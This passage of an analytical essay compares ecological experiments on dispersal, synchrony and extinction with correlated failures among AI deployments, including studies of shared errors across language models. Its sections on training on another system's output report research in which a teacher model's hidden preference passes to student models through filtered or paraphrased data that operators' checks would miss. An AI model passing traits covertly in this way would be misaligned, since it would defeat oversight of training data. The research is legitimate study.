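The prey, the predators or both died out early in 13 of Fox and colleagues' 55 pairs of bottles. These extinctions were unrelated to the dispersal rate and happened too soon for synchrony to explain them. Fox and Vasseur (2013) reviewed their work with such bottles in *Spatial synchrony and persistence in fragmented landscapes* and reported that both local and global extinction seemed largely independent of dispersal and synchrony.

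A later experiment, reported by Laan and Fox (2019) in *An experimental test of the effects of dispersal and the paradox of enrichment*, did find a connection. It used 54 metapopulations of four patches, again with *Tetrahymena* and *Euplotes*, one for each combination of nine dispersal rates and six nutrient levels. Higher nutrient levels make predator and prey numbers fluctuate more widely, an effect known as the paradox of enrichment.

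Dispersal and enrichment both made the predator populations more synchronous, and the more synchronous metapopulations died out sooner. Enrichment had no detectable effect on any single population's risk of dying out. Laan and Fox conclude that enrichment made metapopulations die out sooner mainly by making local extinctions coincide, much as a common cause makes the ten deployments fail together.

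Laan and Fox measured synchrony but did not set it directly, so some other effect of the treatments might have shortened persistence. Fox and colleagues (2017), in *Population extinctions can increase metapopulation persistence*, came closer to a direct test. They kept dispersal high and disrupted synchrony by deliberately wiping out local populations, without otherwise altering the patches. Where high dispersal would have led all the populations to die out together, these local extinctions made the metapopulation last longer. A patch that has just lost its population is out of step with the others, and dispersers from them can recolonize it.

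They call this the spatial hydra effect. It is the strongest experimental evidence here that synchrony itself can drive a metapopulation extinct, but the effect occurs only at intermediate levels of dispersal. *The three regimes of spatial recovery* explains that if dispersal synchronises the patches almost instantly, keeping them out of step would require wiping out local populations so often that the species would go extinct. If dispersal is weak, the populations are unlikely to synchronise. In the simulations in *That which does not kill metapopulations can make them stronger* (Fox 2019), local extinctions that arose without outside interference helped a parasitoid and its host to persist. They did not help a predator and its prey, apparently because they also weakened the rescue effect.

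Experiments on the water flea *Daphnia magna* had different results. Griffen and Drake (2009), in *Environment, but not migration rate, influences extinction risk in experimental metapopulations*, found that more dispersal made populations more synchronous, as expected, but that synchrony had no effect on the time to extinction. Metapopulations lasted longer if they were larger and fluctuated less. Their size and fluctuations both depended on how much light they received, which differed between metapopulations because of an unplanned feature of the set-up. In preliminary results from another experiment, Drake and Griffen (2008), in *Extinction in experimental populations*, reported that dispersal had a negligible effect. Whether the patches were all alike or divided into productive and unproductive ones mattered most.

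The species may behave differently because some come closer to zero than others. *Euplotes* and *Tetrahymena* spend long periods at very low numbers, so having all their populations low at once is dangerous. If water fleas rarely become that scarce, the timing of their low points matters much less. This fits the models, in which synchrony was most dangerous when populations boomed and crashed.

The *Daphnia* results could also reflect small sample sizes. *Scaling of extinction time with habitat size across six orders of magnitude* reports a *Daphnia* experiment with one to 32 patches and 35 populations in all, and describes this as more replication than any earlier work had. Experiments of this size can easily miss a moderate effect of synchrony on extinction.

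### Links that kept populations going

In some experiments, dispersal sustained species that would otherwise have died out quickly. Holyoak and Lawler (1996), in *Persistence of an extinction-prone predator-prey interaction through metapopulation dynamics*, studied *Didinium*, a single-celled predator that tends to eat its prey to extinction. The predators lasted an average of 19 days in isolated 30-millilitre bottles and about 70 days in single large containers. In sets of nine or 25 linked bottles with the same total volume as the large containers, predators and prey were still alive when the experiment ended after 130 days, or 437 predator generations.

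Arriving predators made the prey in a bottle more likely to die out, so dispersal increased the local risk. It still kept the species going, because only a small fraction of the organisms moved in each generation and distant bottles fluctuated independently. Weakly linked bottles did better than one large, fully mixed container, and completely separate bottles did worst.

*Extinction Dynamics in Experimental Metapopulations* reports that connected populations of the small annual plant *Cardamine pensylvanica* also persisted longer than isolated ones, although persistence did not increase in proportion to dispersal. *Experimental demonstration of accelerated extinction in source-sink metapopulations* (Drake and Griffen, 2013) reports that water flea populations lasted longest at intermediate fragmentation.

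Unlike these experiments, Li, Memmott and Clements (2023), in *Corridor quality buffers extinction under extreme droughts in experimental metapopulations*, exposed patches to a worsening shared threat. They studied springtails, tiny soil animals that need damp conditions, in 60 printed plastic landscapes, each with four patches joined in a square by four corridors 28 centimetres long. They watered the corridors every week in half of the landscapes and left them dry in the rest. They then imposed a drought on most of the landscapes by giving the patches less water each week and leaving more and more of them with none. Six landscapes received each combination of treatments.

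Every metapopulation under drought died out by the end of the experiment, while those with steady water remained stable. Wet corridors delayed extinction. In the milder drought, the fitted model gives a lifetime of about 12.6 weeks with dry corridors and 14.6 with wet ones. With wet corridors, populations also shrank more slowly and differed less in size from patch to patch.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. Water made the corridors more habitable as well as easier to cross, so the springtails may have benefited more from extra habitat than from movement. The researchers also report that they accidentally failed to assign the landscapes to treatments at random, so starting numbers differed between treatments. The experiment lasted only about five generations, too short to show much about synchronous cycles. Even at face value, the benefit was a delay of about two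 weeks, because the drought eventually reached every patch and left nowhere to recolonise from.

### Networks divided into modules

Gilarranz and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact in experimental metapopulations*, changed the layout of the links between patches rather than how much animals moved. In a modular network, patches form groups that have many links within them and few between them. Theory predicts that this layout will limit how far local damage spreads, and this experiment was the first to test the prediction with living populations. The experiment is also the closest ecological counterpart to limiting the coupling between AI deployments without removing it.

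The team used the same species of springtail as in the drought experiment. Hundreds of animals lived in each network and walked freely between patches, while image-recognition software counted them. *Networks on the workbench* (Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues, 2014), an earlier report on the work, describes how the team drastically reduced the population of one patch and tracked numbers across the network before and after.

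They then compared patches that were the same number of links from the damaged one. Those in the damaged patch's module held fewer animals than those in other modules. Distance alone protects patches in any network, but here it was equal, so the difference came from the modules. In highly modular networks, the damage stayed within the module where it began.

A loss of animals can spread from patch to patch even though nothing harmful travels along the links. This is probably because neighbouring patches keep sending out dispersers but receive fewer from the damaged patch, so their own numbers fall, and then those of their neighbours. Modules slow the spread because few animals cross between them.

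Modularity can also reduce the total population when there is no disturbance, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for its protective effect. In 2014 the team saw no trend in total numbers when they compared experimental networks of the same size but different modularity. In the mathematical model they analysed for the 2017 paper, however, more modular networks held fewer animals in total when there was no disturbance. With even a small local shock, the animals saved in other modules made up for the difference. *The Importance of Being Modular* (Sales-Pardo, 2017), a commentary published alongside the paper, describes the same trade-off, with modular networks holding larger populations after a shock, even a strong one, and non-modular networks holding larger populations without one.

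Whether modules are worthwhile therefore depends partly on how often shocks occur. If modules reduce the total population by 2% in every generation and save 30% of it in a generation with a shock, they raise average numbers only when shocks occur more than once every 15 generations. Someone mainly concerned with preventing total extinction might accept the 2% loss even if shocks were much rarer.

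Gilarranz and colleagues damaged one patch and measured how far the effect reached. Their experiment supports dividing a network into modules as a defence against damage that starts in one place and spreads. They did not test whether modules keep population cycles out of step or prevent global extinction, and module boundaries would not stop a drought that dries every patch directly.

Dey and Joshi (2007), in *Local perturbations do not affect stability of laboratory fruitfly metapopulations*, added flies to one population in every generation. That population became steadier, but the metapopulation as a whole did not. In their simulations, supporting more of the populations or changing the rate of dispersal did not change this result.

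### Dispersal and shared weather

In the laboratory, researchers can vary dispersal and the environment separately. Desharnais, Reuman and colleagues did this in *Temporal scale of environmental correlations affects ecological synchrony* (2018), using 12 pairs of flour beetle populations over 80 weeks. They varied the amount of flour, which the beetles live in and eat. In half of the pairs, slow changes in flour were similar in both populations and fast changes were opposite. The other half had the reverse pattern. Over the whole experiment, the correlation between the two flour supplies was exactly zero in every pair.

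Even so, populations with no dispersal were strongly correlated. The correlation between adult numbers was 0.61 when the slow changes matched and −0.71 when they were opposite, because adult numbers mostly followed the slow changes. An ecologist who checked only the overall correlation of the environment would have wrongly ruled out the Moran effect.

When the researchers exchanged 25% of the adults every two weeks, these correlations rose to 0.90 and 0.73. They did not move the larvae, whose correlation stayed near −0.5 in one environment and fell from 0.41 to 0.25 in the other. Dispersal thus synchronised the adults but had little effect on the larvae, so whether two populations appeared synchronous depended on which life stage was counted.

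These beetle populations would have settled at a steady level in constant conditions, so the result conflicts with Fox and Vasseur's conclusion that dispersal can synchronise only populations that cycle. The amount of movement may explain the difference, since a quarter of the adults every two weeks is far more than the small number that synchronised the bottles. If steady populations do need that much exchange to synchronise, dispersal is a smaller concern for most wild species. Fox and colleagues estimate that no more than about 30% of natural populations cycle.

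Outside the laboratory, ecologists usually have to infer the causes of synchrony from long records. Desharnais and colleagues cite an analysis of the dates on which 20 aphid species first flew each year between 1976 and 2010. In 18 of the species, shared winter climate accounted for an average of 80% of the synchrony over long timescales. Climate was therefore the main cause in those species, though dispersal may also have contributed.

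Other field comparisons suggest that dispersal matters too. Fox and colleagues point to studies in which populations of species that travel farther fluctuate in synchrony over longer distances, and argue that climate can't explain all the synchrony in nature. These comparisons can only suggest an effect of dispersal, since species that travel far may differ from the rest in many other ways.

Field records also show recolonisation offsetting local extinction. *Genetic Drift Shapes the Evolution of a Highly Dynamic Metapopulation* describes water fleas in rock pools along the coasts of Finland and Sweden. The fleas occupy about 20% of the pools, and each year they disappear from about a fifth of those and colonise about 5% of the empty ones. Losses and gains each come to around 4% of all pools a year, so the number of occupied pools stays roughly constant.

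None of these field studies documents a species that died out everywhere because dispersal had synchronised its populations. The link from synchrony to global extinction rests on models and small laboratory populations, whose results conflict. Fox and Vasseur add that synchronous cycles in nature often persist for very long periods, and infer that synchrony adds little to the risk of extinction even in species that cycle. Their inference may be too optimistic, because a species that synchrony wiped out long ago would have left no population counts for ecologists to study. The nearest natural example here is the Glanville fritillary's crash in the summer of 2018, and there is no sign that dispersal caused it.

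## Which kinds of AI coupling resemble dispersal

Dispersal lets events in one patch change the state of another. Some things that AI deployments share work this way. Others affect every deployment from outside, as a drought affects every meadow, and research on dispersal is of little use for understanding them.

| What deployments share | Closest ecological counterpart | How a fault reaches other deployments | Where the likeness breaks down |
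|---|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Clones with one shared weakness | It doesn't travel, because every copy already has it | Copies fail together only if the same trigger reaches them |
| Updates from a provider | Moran effect | The provider sends it to all of them | A bad update stays until someone replaces it |
| Infrastructure | Moran effect | One outage stops every user of the service | Users who switch to a rival service can overload it |
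| Messages and shared memory | Dispersal | One agent passes it to the next | The sender of a message keeps a copy |
| Exchanged weights | Dispersal | Each learner mixes others' weights into its own | Training is not population growth |
| Training on another system's output | Between dispersal and the Moran effect | It passes through the data at the next training run | One system can reach many others at once |

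### Weights, updates and infrastructure

Deployments with identical weights are like cloned plants. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) gives the example of the potato blight that contributed to the Irish famine of the 1840s. Growing a single crop meant that a disease able to kill one plant could kill the next, although it didn't cause the blight itself.

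Suppose that ten copies of a model each give a wrong answer to 5% of inputs, and always to the same ones. If the copies receive unrelated inputs, their failures are independent, and all ten fail in the same trial about once in 10¹³ trials, as would ten different models with the same error rate. Now suppose that in a tenth of trials all ten receive the same input, perhaps because a news story leads users everywhere to ask the same question. The chance that all ten fail rises to about 0.1 × 0.05, or once in 200 trials. The correlation between any two copies' failures is then 0.1, the same as the share of trials with a common input. Shared weights make the copies fail on the same inputs, but their failures are correlated only if they tend to receive those inputs at the same time.

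In terms of Moran's theorem, identical weights correspond to the populations' identical rules of growth, and the common input to their shared weather.

An update that a provider pushes to all its customers resembles weather more than dispersal. No deployment passes it to another, so cutting the links between deployments would not stop it. Unlike weather, an update can be held back or withdrawn by the provider. An update can also act as a channel for dispersal if the provider trains it on conversations from its customers' deployments. A fault in one deployment may then reach all the others through the provider, much as migrants from one patch reach the rest through a common pool.

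Arguments that compare machines with animals can confuse failures that spread through connections with failures that have a common cause. *Disrupting the Coming Robot Stampedes* (2018) attributes dangerous mass behaviour to similarity between machines combined with dense connections between them. In its fictional example, thousands of identical self-driving cars leave a closed freeway near Los Angeles, choose the same detour and drive into a wildfire that their maps don't show. They all make this error because they run the same software on the same outdated map, not because one car passes it to another. The routing system saves the remaining cars once it detects that wrecks have blocked the road, so cutting the cars' links would probably have made the disaster worse. The paper proposes diversity as the remedy. In a second version of the story, a badly made car of a different model breaks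 down early and blocks the road, which saves hundreds of lives. Diversity is a sensible defence against a common cause, but the example provides little evidence that connections are dangerous.

### Messages and shared memory

Messages and shared memory link agents much as dispersal links patches. But messages usually come in bursts, while most of the ecological models assume steady exchange. *The synchronized dynamics of time-varying networks* (Ghosh, Frasca and colleagues, 2021) reviews what happens when links switch on and off. If they switch much faster than the linked systems change, the network behaves roughly as if every link were always on at its average strength. Two agents that exchange messages for six minutes in every hour might then count as permanently linked at a tenth of full strength if their states change over days, but not if their states change within minutes.

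A more serious difference is that a migrant leaves its original population, while an agent that sends a message keeps the information it sent. If an agent sends a false claim to nine others, there may then be ten copies of it. Faults passed on in messages therefore spread more like an infection than like migrating butterflies. The steadying effect of dispersal in the linear models depends on movement leaving the total unchanged, so those models give no reason to expect the same benefit from messages.

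### Training on another system's output

If two companies train their models on the same encyclopedia, its errors can affect both models, but neither model affects the other. But if one company trains its model on text that the other's model wrote, traits can pass from one model to the other.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small "teacher" models a preference for a particular animal and had them generate sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences, trained "student" models on them, and measured how likely each student was to name the animal. When teacher and student began as the same model, the student preferred the animal more strongly than every comparison student did in 97% of runs in one model family and 86% in another. When the two differed in initial weights, training data, size or architecture, this happened in 14% to 48%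 of runs. Among the students that exceeded every comparison student, the likelihood of naming the animal typically rose by 35 or 10 percentage points for matching models, depending on the family, and by 0.8 to 6 points for the others.

Tang and colleagues' results show that such transfer can occur between model families, though weakly. Earlier work had suggested that it needs a shared starting point, which would have limited it to closely related models. In their experiments, some models were effective teachers but poor students, so transfer from A to B could be far stronger than from B to A. The formulas for λ above assume equally strong exchange in both directions.

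This kind of coupling can be hard to detect. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a teacher model to love a certain animal and trained student models on its faithful paraphrases of other text. The students' preference for the animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, and it rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. An operator who checked the training data for signs of the preference would have missed it.

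Models pass traits to other models trained on their output, as in dispersal, but usually in one direction and only when someone trains a new version. If hundreds of companies train on one popular model's output, that model is also a shared cause of any errors their models inherit.

Hodel and West studied models that learned from one another. They trained 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model on separate parts of a fixed body of text. They then pooled and shuffled everything the models generated, divided it among them as the next round's training data, and repeated this for ten rounds. The single model did best at first but deteriorated fastest. The group of four had the best average performance over all ten rounds. The sixteen models began badly because each had only a sixteenth of the data, but they improved.

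These results favour several different models over one, at least over many rounds. They don't show whether less exchange would help, because every group pooled all its output. Average performance can also fall without any two models failing at the same time.

### Learners that average their weights

The closest match to the ecological criteria is a way of training models without a central server. Several computers, called nodes, each train their own copy of a model on their own data. After every training step, each node replaces its weights with an average of its own and its neighbours'. *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* (2017) showed that in long enough runs this method can converge at the same rate as training through a central server.

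Koloskova, Stich and Jaggi (2019), in *Decentralized Stochastic Optimization and Gossip Algorithms with Compressed Communication*, describe the averaging by a matrix W that lists how much each node takes from every other. Exchange is equally strong in both directions, and each row and column of W adds up to 1. Let xᵢ(t) be the weights of node i after t rounds of averaging, and let x̄ be the average across all nodes. Then

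Σ‖xᵢ(t) − x̄‖² ≤ |λ|²ᵗ · Σ‖xᵢ(0) − x̄‖²,

where λ is the subdominant eigenvalue of W. The proof is short. Averaging leaves x̄ unchanged, just as dispersal leaves the total population unchanged, so only the differences from x̄ can change. Since W can't leave any pattern of differences at more than |λ| times its old size, the typical distance from the average shrinks by at least that factor in every round.

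If each node keeps a fraction 1 − m of its own weights and takes the rest equally from the other nodes, W is the dispersal matrix of the ten-patch model and λ is the same number. With ten nodes and m = 0.1, λ is 0.889 under equal exchange and 0.981 on a ring. After 20 rounds, the remaining difference is

- 0.889²⁰, or about 9%, under equal exchange
- 0.981²⁰, or about 68%, on the ring.

Halving a difference takes about six rounds under equal exchange and 36 on the ring. The ring figures describe the slowest-fading pattern, in which nodes on opposite sides of the ring differ. If one node starts different and the other nine agree, only about 34% of the typical distance from the average remains after 20 rounds, because much of that difference is between neighbours and fades quickly. *Beyond spectral gap* (2022) argues more generally that measures based on λ describe averaging well in the long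 run but poorly in the early rounds.

Although averaging alone can only make nodes more alike, training between rounds can pull them apart, as chaotic growth does to populations. Suppose some weight has a different target value at each node, set by that node's data, and each training step moves the weight a tenth of the way towards its target. With the same ten nodes, the differences between nodes settle at about 44% of the gap between targets under equal exchange, and at up to 84% on the ring. If all the nodes have the same target, the differences shrink to zero in both networks.

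*Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD* (Takezawa, Koloskova and Stich, 2026) reports a similar contrast in experiments. The pattern of links had a large effect on training when nodes had different data, and little effect when their data were alike. Older theory used only λ and predicted a large effect in both cases. The paper's analysis uses every eigenvalue of the matrix. For the ten nodes here, the penalty from random training noise is nearly seven times as large on the ring as under equal exchange by the older formula, and about twice as large by the newer one. When the nodes' data are alike, this common cause already makes the nodes change in similar ways, so the links matter less.

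The match is between how fast weights converge and how fast populations become alike. Convergence alone doesn't produce correlated failures, because even if the ten nodes became identical, they would fail together only when the same troublesome input reached them all. Averaging also speeds up learning. In Koloskova and colleagues' analysis, n nodes that average their weights learn roughly n times as fast as one node alone after the early rounds. Cutting the links to keep the nodes different would give up much of that gain.

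The match is also limited in practice, because most deployments of the kind described earlier run fixed weights from a provider and never average them with anyone else's.

### What the ecological result needs

Earn, Levin and Rohani's simulations link dispersal to the extinction of a whole species. The same argument would apply to AI deployments only if their local states fluctuate, exchange between deployments synchronises those states, recovery depends on healthy neighbours, and collective failure is hard to reverse.

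Populations rise and fall even in constant weather, and dispersal can synchronise these fluctuations. A deployment with fixed weights and no memory starts every conversation in the same state, so exchange between such deployments has nothing to synchronise. Agents that keep a memory, adjust to feedback or continue to train have states that drift, and a backlog of unfinished work can grow and shrink as a population does. The ecological argument also depends on low points, when a system can be destroyed by a shock it would normally survive. An agent that has nearly used up its budget may be at such a point, but there is no general reason to expect AI systems to boom and crash as populations do under the logistic map at high r.

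Migration and weight averaging make states more alike by arithmetic, but messages between agents may make them less alike. An agent that learns that a colleague is handling the billing queries may turn to refunds instead, and one that reviews another's work may catch its errors. Experiments are needed to determine whether messages make agents more alike.

The analogy is weakest for recovery. An empty meadow stays empty until butterflies arrive from another meadow, whereas an operator can restore a failed deployment from a backup even when every other deployment has failed. In the earlier example with a common cause, all ten deployments fail together about once in 100 trials. If they were populations and a joint failure were final, the species would last about 100 trials. If operators can restore the deployments within one trial, all ten are down about 1% of the time, and if restoration takes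 ten trials, about 9%. Recovery speed therefore matters as much as the frequency of joint failure, but the ecological models of extinction don't include it.

Backups protect much less if they contain the same fault. If a model fails because of a flaw in its weights, restoring the same weights restores the flaw. If false entries spread through a shared memory for a month before anyone notices, last week's backup will contain them too. The tools operators need for the repair may also run on the cloud service that has failed. Some AI systems could recover as patches do, from their neighbours. A node that crashes during decentralised training might copy its weights from a neighbour, but this works only if the neighbour's weights are sound.

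Unlike extinction, an outage is also temporary, but the harm done during it may be permanent, such as a payment to a thief or a patient wrongly sent home. That harm can occur without every deployment failing. Suppose that in a group of ten hospitals, the others can cover for two whose triage assistants are down, but not for six. Six simultaneous failures would then be dangerous, but a model of total extinction wouldn't count them.

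Agents with a long-lived shared memory and no clean backup come closest to meeting all four conditions. For most other deployments, ecological theory may help explain why failures coincide, but its conclusions about permanent loss do not apply.

### The precedent in banking

Ecologists have offered their theories to another field before. In 2006 the US National Academies and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together experts in finance, ecology and engineering to compare how whole systems fail. *Ecology for bankers* (May, Levin and Sugihara, 2008) discussed the resulting report early in the financial crisis. Simon Levin had helped develop the criteria for synchrony.

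"Ecology for Bankers" drew on the principle that dividing a system into compartments can stop damage from spreading, as firebreaks do in a forest. But it also warned that the wrong divisions could keep cash from reaching the banks that needed it and make a collapse more likely, as in the bank runs before the Great Depression. Even with excellent data, it was hard to know which links to study. In Fedwire, a US payment system, 66 banks accounted for 75% of the daily value of transfers, but panic might instead spread through rumours or through what banks owed one another. The same problem could arise with AI, because a complete log of messages between agents would not show a trait that had passed through training data.

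Haldane and May (2011), in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, showed how similarity can make each bank safer but the system more fragile. Suppose there are five banks and five unrelated types of asset, each with a 1% chance of losing enough value to ruin a bank that holds nothing else. If each bank holds a different asset, each has a 1% chance of failing, and all five fail together with probability 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If every bank instead holds a fifth of each asset, their formula puts each bank's chance of failing at (5 × 0.01)⁵/5!, or about 2.6 in a billion. Since the banks are identical, that is also the chance that all five fail.

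Similarity makes total collapse 26 times more likely, even though no bank has lent to another. It acts as a common cause, much as it does for deployments that share weights. But the example hardly supports making the banks different, because similarity also makes individual failures millions of times rarer, and total collapse remains extremely unlikely. Similarity would be more worrying if the assets tended to lose value together, as they often do in a crisis.

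When a bank fails, the banks that lent to it divide the loss, so each loses less if there are many of them. In Haldane and May's model, more links between banks therefore make a chain of failures less likely, but a chain that does continue involves more banks. Messages between AI agents don't divide the harm in this way, because each recipient can get the whole of a false claim.

Later sections examine whether common causes or contagion matter more for AI. In banking, Haldane and May say that outside events such as recessions have historically been the largest single source of trouble. Elsinger, Lehar and Summer (2006) reached a compatible conclusion in *Risk Assessment for Banking Systems*, using data on every Austrian bank. They found that similar holdings were the main source of risk to the system, while contagion was rare but could wipe out a major part of it. Their model, described in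 an earlier version of the paper (2002), separates banks that fail directly because of an economic shock from those that fail only because other banks did.

Haldane and May acknowledged major differences between banks and ecosystems but recommended more diversity and modularity in banking. In *Proposing policy by analogy is risky* (2011), the physicist Neil Johnson objected to basing policy on such comparisons, arguing that tiny changes in a model's assumptions, including what counts as a link, can turn a stable system into an unstable one. He wanted the models rigorously tested against financial data before anyone used them to propose policies. The economist Thomas Lux, writing alongside him, replied that similar patterns of connection may produce similar behaviour in very different systems, and that economists had neglected those patterns by studying banks one at a time. Lux also wanted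 better data on how banks were connected.

Johnson's objection has considerable force for AI, because the ecological models' predictions reverse when their assumptions change. For example, the effect of dispersal on synchrony depends on whether populations recover gradually or overshoot, and nobody has established which of these, if either, describes linked AI agents. Lux's reply justifies investigating the analogy, but not redesigning systems because of it. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) presents a different ecological model, in which a group of misaligned agents grows only above a critical size. Crawley and Tanaka rightly call it a toy theory and invite others to test its assumptions.

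### Telling dispersal from common cause

Cutting the links between deployments can help distinguish dispersal from a common cause. If an operator picks some groups of deployments at random and cuts every link between the deployments in those groups, but leaves their weights, updates and infrastructure alone, the correlation between their failures should fall well below that in the other groups if dispersal drives it, and change little if a common cause does. A correlation that falls but stays well above zero would suggest that both contribute.

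The cut needs to be nearly complete, because Fox and colleagues' bottle experiments suggest that a partial cut can change little even when the links are the cause.

The reverse experiment keeps the links and varies what the deployments share, for instance by giving them different models or sending updates to only half of them. This should lower the correlation if the shared model or update is responsible. Some faults may need both a link and a shared model, like a harmful message that spreads easily but works only on one model. Either cutting the links or diversifying the models would then reduce joint failures, so a reduction in one experiment would not rule out the other explanation.

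As another test, an operator could plant a harmless false statement in one agent's memory and watch where it appears. If faults pass along the links, the statement should reach that agent's neighbours before more distant agents. A common cause would produce failures in no such order, often at nearly the same time. Ecologists use natural markers for a similar purpose. *Temporal variation in spatial genetic structure during population outbreaks* (2019) examines genetic differences between populations to help determine whether movement or the environment synchronised them.

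Operators who can't experiment must rely on weaker evidence. If dispersal causes synchrony, synchrony should fall with distance, but *A Simultaneous Test of Synchrony Causal Factors in Muskrat and Mink Fur Returns* notes that the environment can produce the same pattern. For AI, a fair comparison would need pairs of deployments that share a provider but differ in how much traffic passes between them.

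Changes in synchrony over time may also help distinguish dispersal from a common cause. *Disentangling How Climate and Dispersal Drive Temporal Trends in Synchronous Population Dynamics* (2025) examines whether climate or dispersal accounts for such changes. If failures among AI deployments became more correlated after operators added message links, with the models unchanged, that would point to dispersal. A common cause would be more likely if the correlation rose after many deployments switched to the same model, with the links unchanged.

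All these tests need long records, because joint failures are rare. In the example of ten deployments with a common cause, a given pair fails together about 12 times in 1,000 trials, compared with two or three times if their failures were independent. In 100 trials, the expected counts are about 1 and 0.25, too low to tell the two cases apart.

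## Errors that AI models share through common training and information

If two AI models make the same mistakes without exchanging messages, the cause must be something they already had in common or something about the questions, not dispersal while they run. Several research teams have measured how often this happens by giving many models the same test separately and comparing their errors.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

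*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It covers the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. It also covers 20 models' ratings of how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues counted how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so models that erred at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, so random errors would match about 13% of the time, but the average pair agreed 42% of the time. One Helm pair, from Google and the company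 Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

To find out which pairs agreed most, they fitted a regression, an equation that estimates each pair's agreement from features of its two models. For Helm it is

agreement = 0.602 + 0.022 (if one company made both) + 0.055·a₁ + 0.054·a₂ + 0.026·a₁a₂,

where a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies, in standard deviations above or below the average. Two models of average accuracy from different companies have an expected agreement of 60%. If both are one standard deviation more accurate, it rises to 74%, while a shared company adds only 2 points. On the Hugging Face questions the order is different. The same rise in accuracy adds 5 points there, a shared company 7 and a shared base architecture (the underlying design of the network) 8. In the résumé ratings,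 a shared company made no clear difference.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with another measure. They started from how often two models give the same answer, right or wrong, and corrected for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On questions with four options, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on about 81% of questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is about 0.46. Goel and colleagues also accounted for the probability each model gave each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

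Neither measure shows that better models fail together more often. Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions, and the answer key is wrong for two of them. The two models in a weak pair miss the same 40 questions, and the two in a strong pair miss the same five. All four models give the true answer to the two faulty questions, so these count as misses for both pairs. On the other questions they miss, the models in each pair choose the same wrong answer only by chance. The weak pair then agrees on 37% of its joint errors and the strong pair on 60%, even though the strong pair's training has no more in common. But the strong pair gives the same wrong answer to only three questions, compared with about 15 for the weak pair.

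Questions with one very tempting wrong option would have the same effect. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that more accurate models may prefer the closer ones. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain their trend. Faulty or misleading questions could still explain part of it.

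Nearly all the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier. Newer work has examined later models and measured joint failure more directly, and its results are more mixed on whether greater capability makes models' errors more alike.

### How models trained apart come to fail together

Some inputs are hard for everyone, and that alone makes failures coincide. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula that the reliability researchers Eckhardt and Lee developed for software. Let b(x) be the chance that one system makes an error on input x, and t(x) the chance that a second system misses that error. If nothing but the input links them, then

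chance that both fail = (average of b) × (average of t) + covariance of b and t.

Suppose two systems each have a 1% chance of failing on an easy input and a 19% chance of failing on a hard one, and half of all inputs are hard. Each system fails 10% of the time, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of inputs. The actual rate is 1.8%, because the same inputs are hard for both systems. Shared training raises the rate further by making more of the same inputs hard for both. Ghanem argues that buying from two vendors removes only some of what two models may share. Their training text may overlap, one may have learned from the other's output, and their operators may run them with the same tools and instructions.

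In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) work out when models trained on one dataset must all fail on the same case. They distinguish failures due to a gap in the data from failures due to chance in training, such as a model's random starting weights.

If a group makes up one in 1,000 of a population, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including no one from the group. When that happens, every model trained on the sample has no data about the group, and training more models on it does not help. A larger sample would help, since a sample of 5,000 would miss the group less than 1% of the time.

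Separate training runs are less likely to share failures that are due to chance in training. If each run has an independent 10% chance of getting some case wrong, the chance that three runs on the same data all get it wrong is 1 in 1,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the chance of a joint failure shrinks exponentially as the number of runs grows. Using ten copies of one trained model does not reduce that chance, because they all come from a single run.

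### Judging from their writing which models will fail together

A model's provider is a crude guide to how different it is from others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to measure the difference from what the models wrote. They collected responses by 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a file compressor, a program that shortens text by exploiting patterns in it. If C(x) is the compressed length of response x, and C(xy) that of two responses joined together, the distance between the responses is

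[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

If one response compresses to 100 bytes, another to 120, and the two joined together to 150, the distance is (150 − 100)/120, or 0.42. The distance is close to 0 for two nearly identical responses, because the second adds almost nothing to the compressed file, and close to 1 for two with no patterns in common.

Part of this distance depends only on how long the responses are and which characters they contain. To remove that part, Tieman and Markou randomly shuffled the bytes of each response 20 times and measured the distances between the shuffled versions. They then used a regression to predict the real distances from the shuffled ones. Their measure of how differently two models put a response together is the part of the real distance that the regression could not predict, averaged over all the prompts.

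They compared this measure with the models' errors on ten families of benchmark questions unrelated to the prompts. Pairs of models whose writing differed more tended to share fewer wrong answers. With the models' accuracy and how similar their responses were in meaning held fixed, the average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative in all ten families but clearly different from zero in only four.

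A correlation of that size accounts for about 5% of the variation. The correlation weakened to between −0.11 and −0.13 when Tieman and Markou used better measures of meaning. Versions of the compression measure that removed each model's general tendencies and kept only what was particular to the pair correlated more strongly, at between −0.25 and −0.34. An operator could use these scores to choose between candidate pairs, but they leave most of the differences between pairs unexplained.

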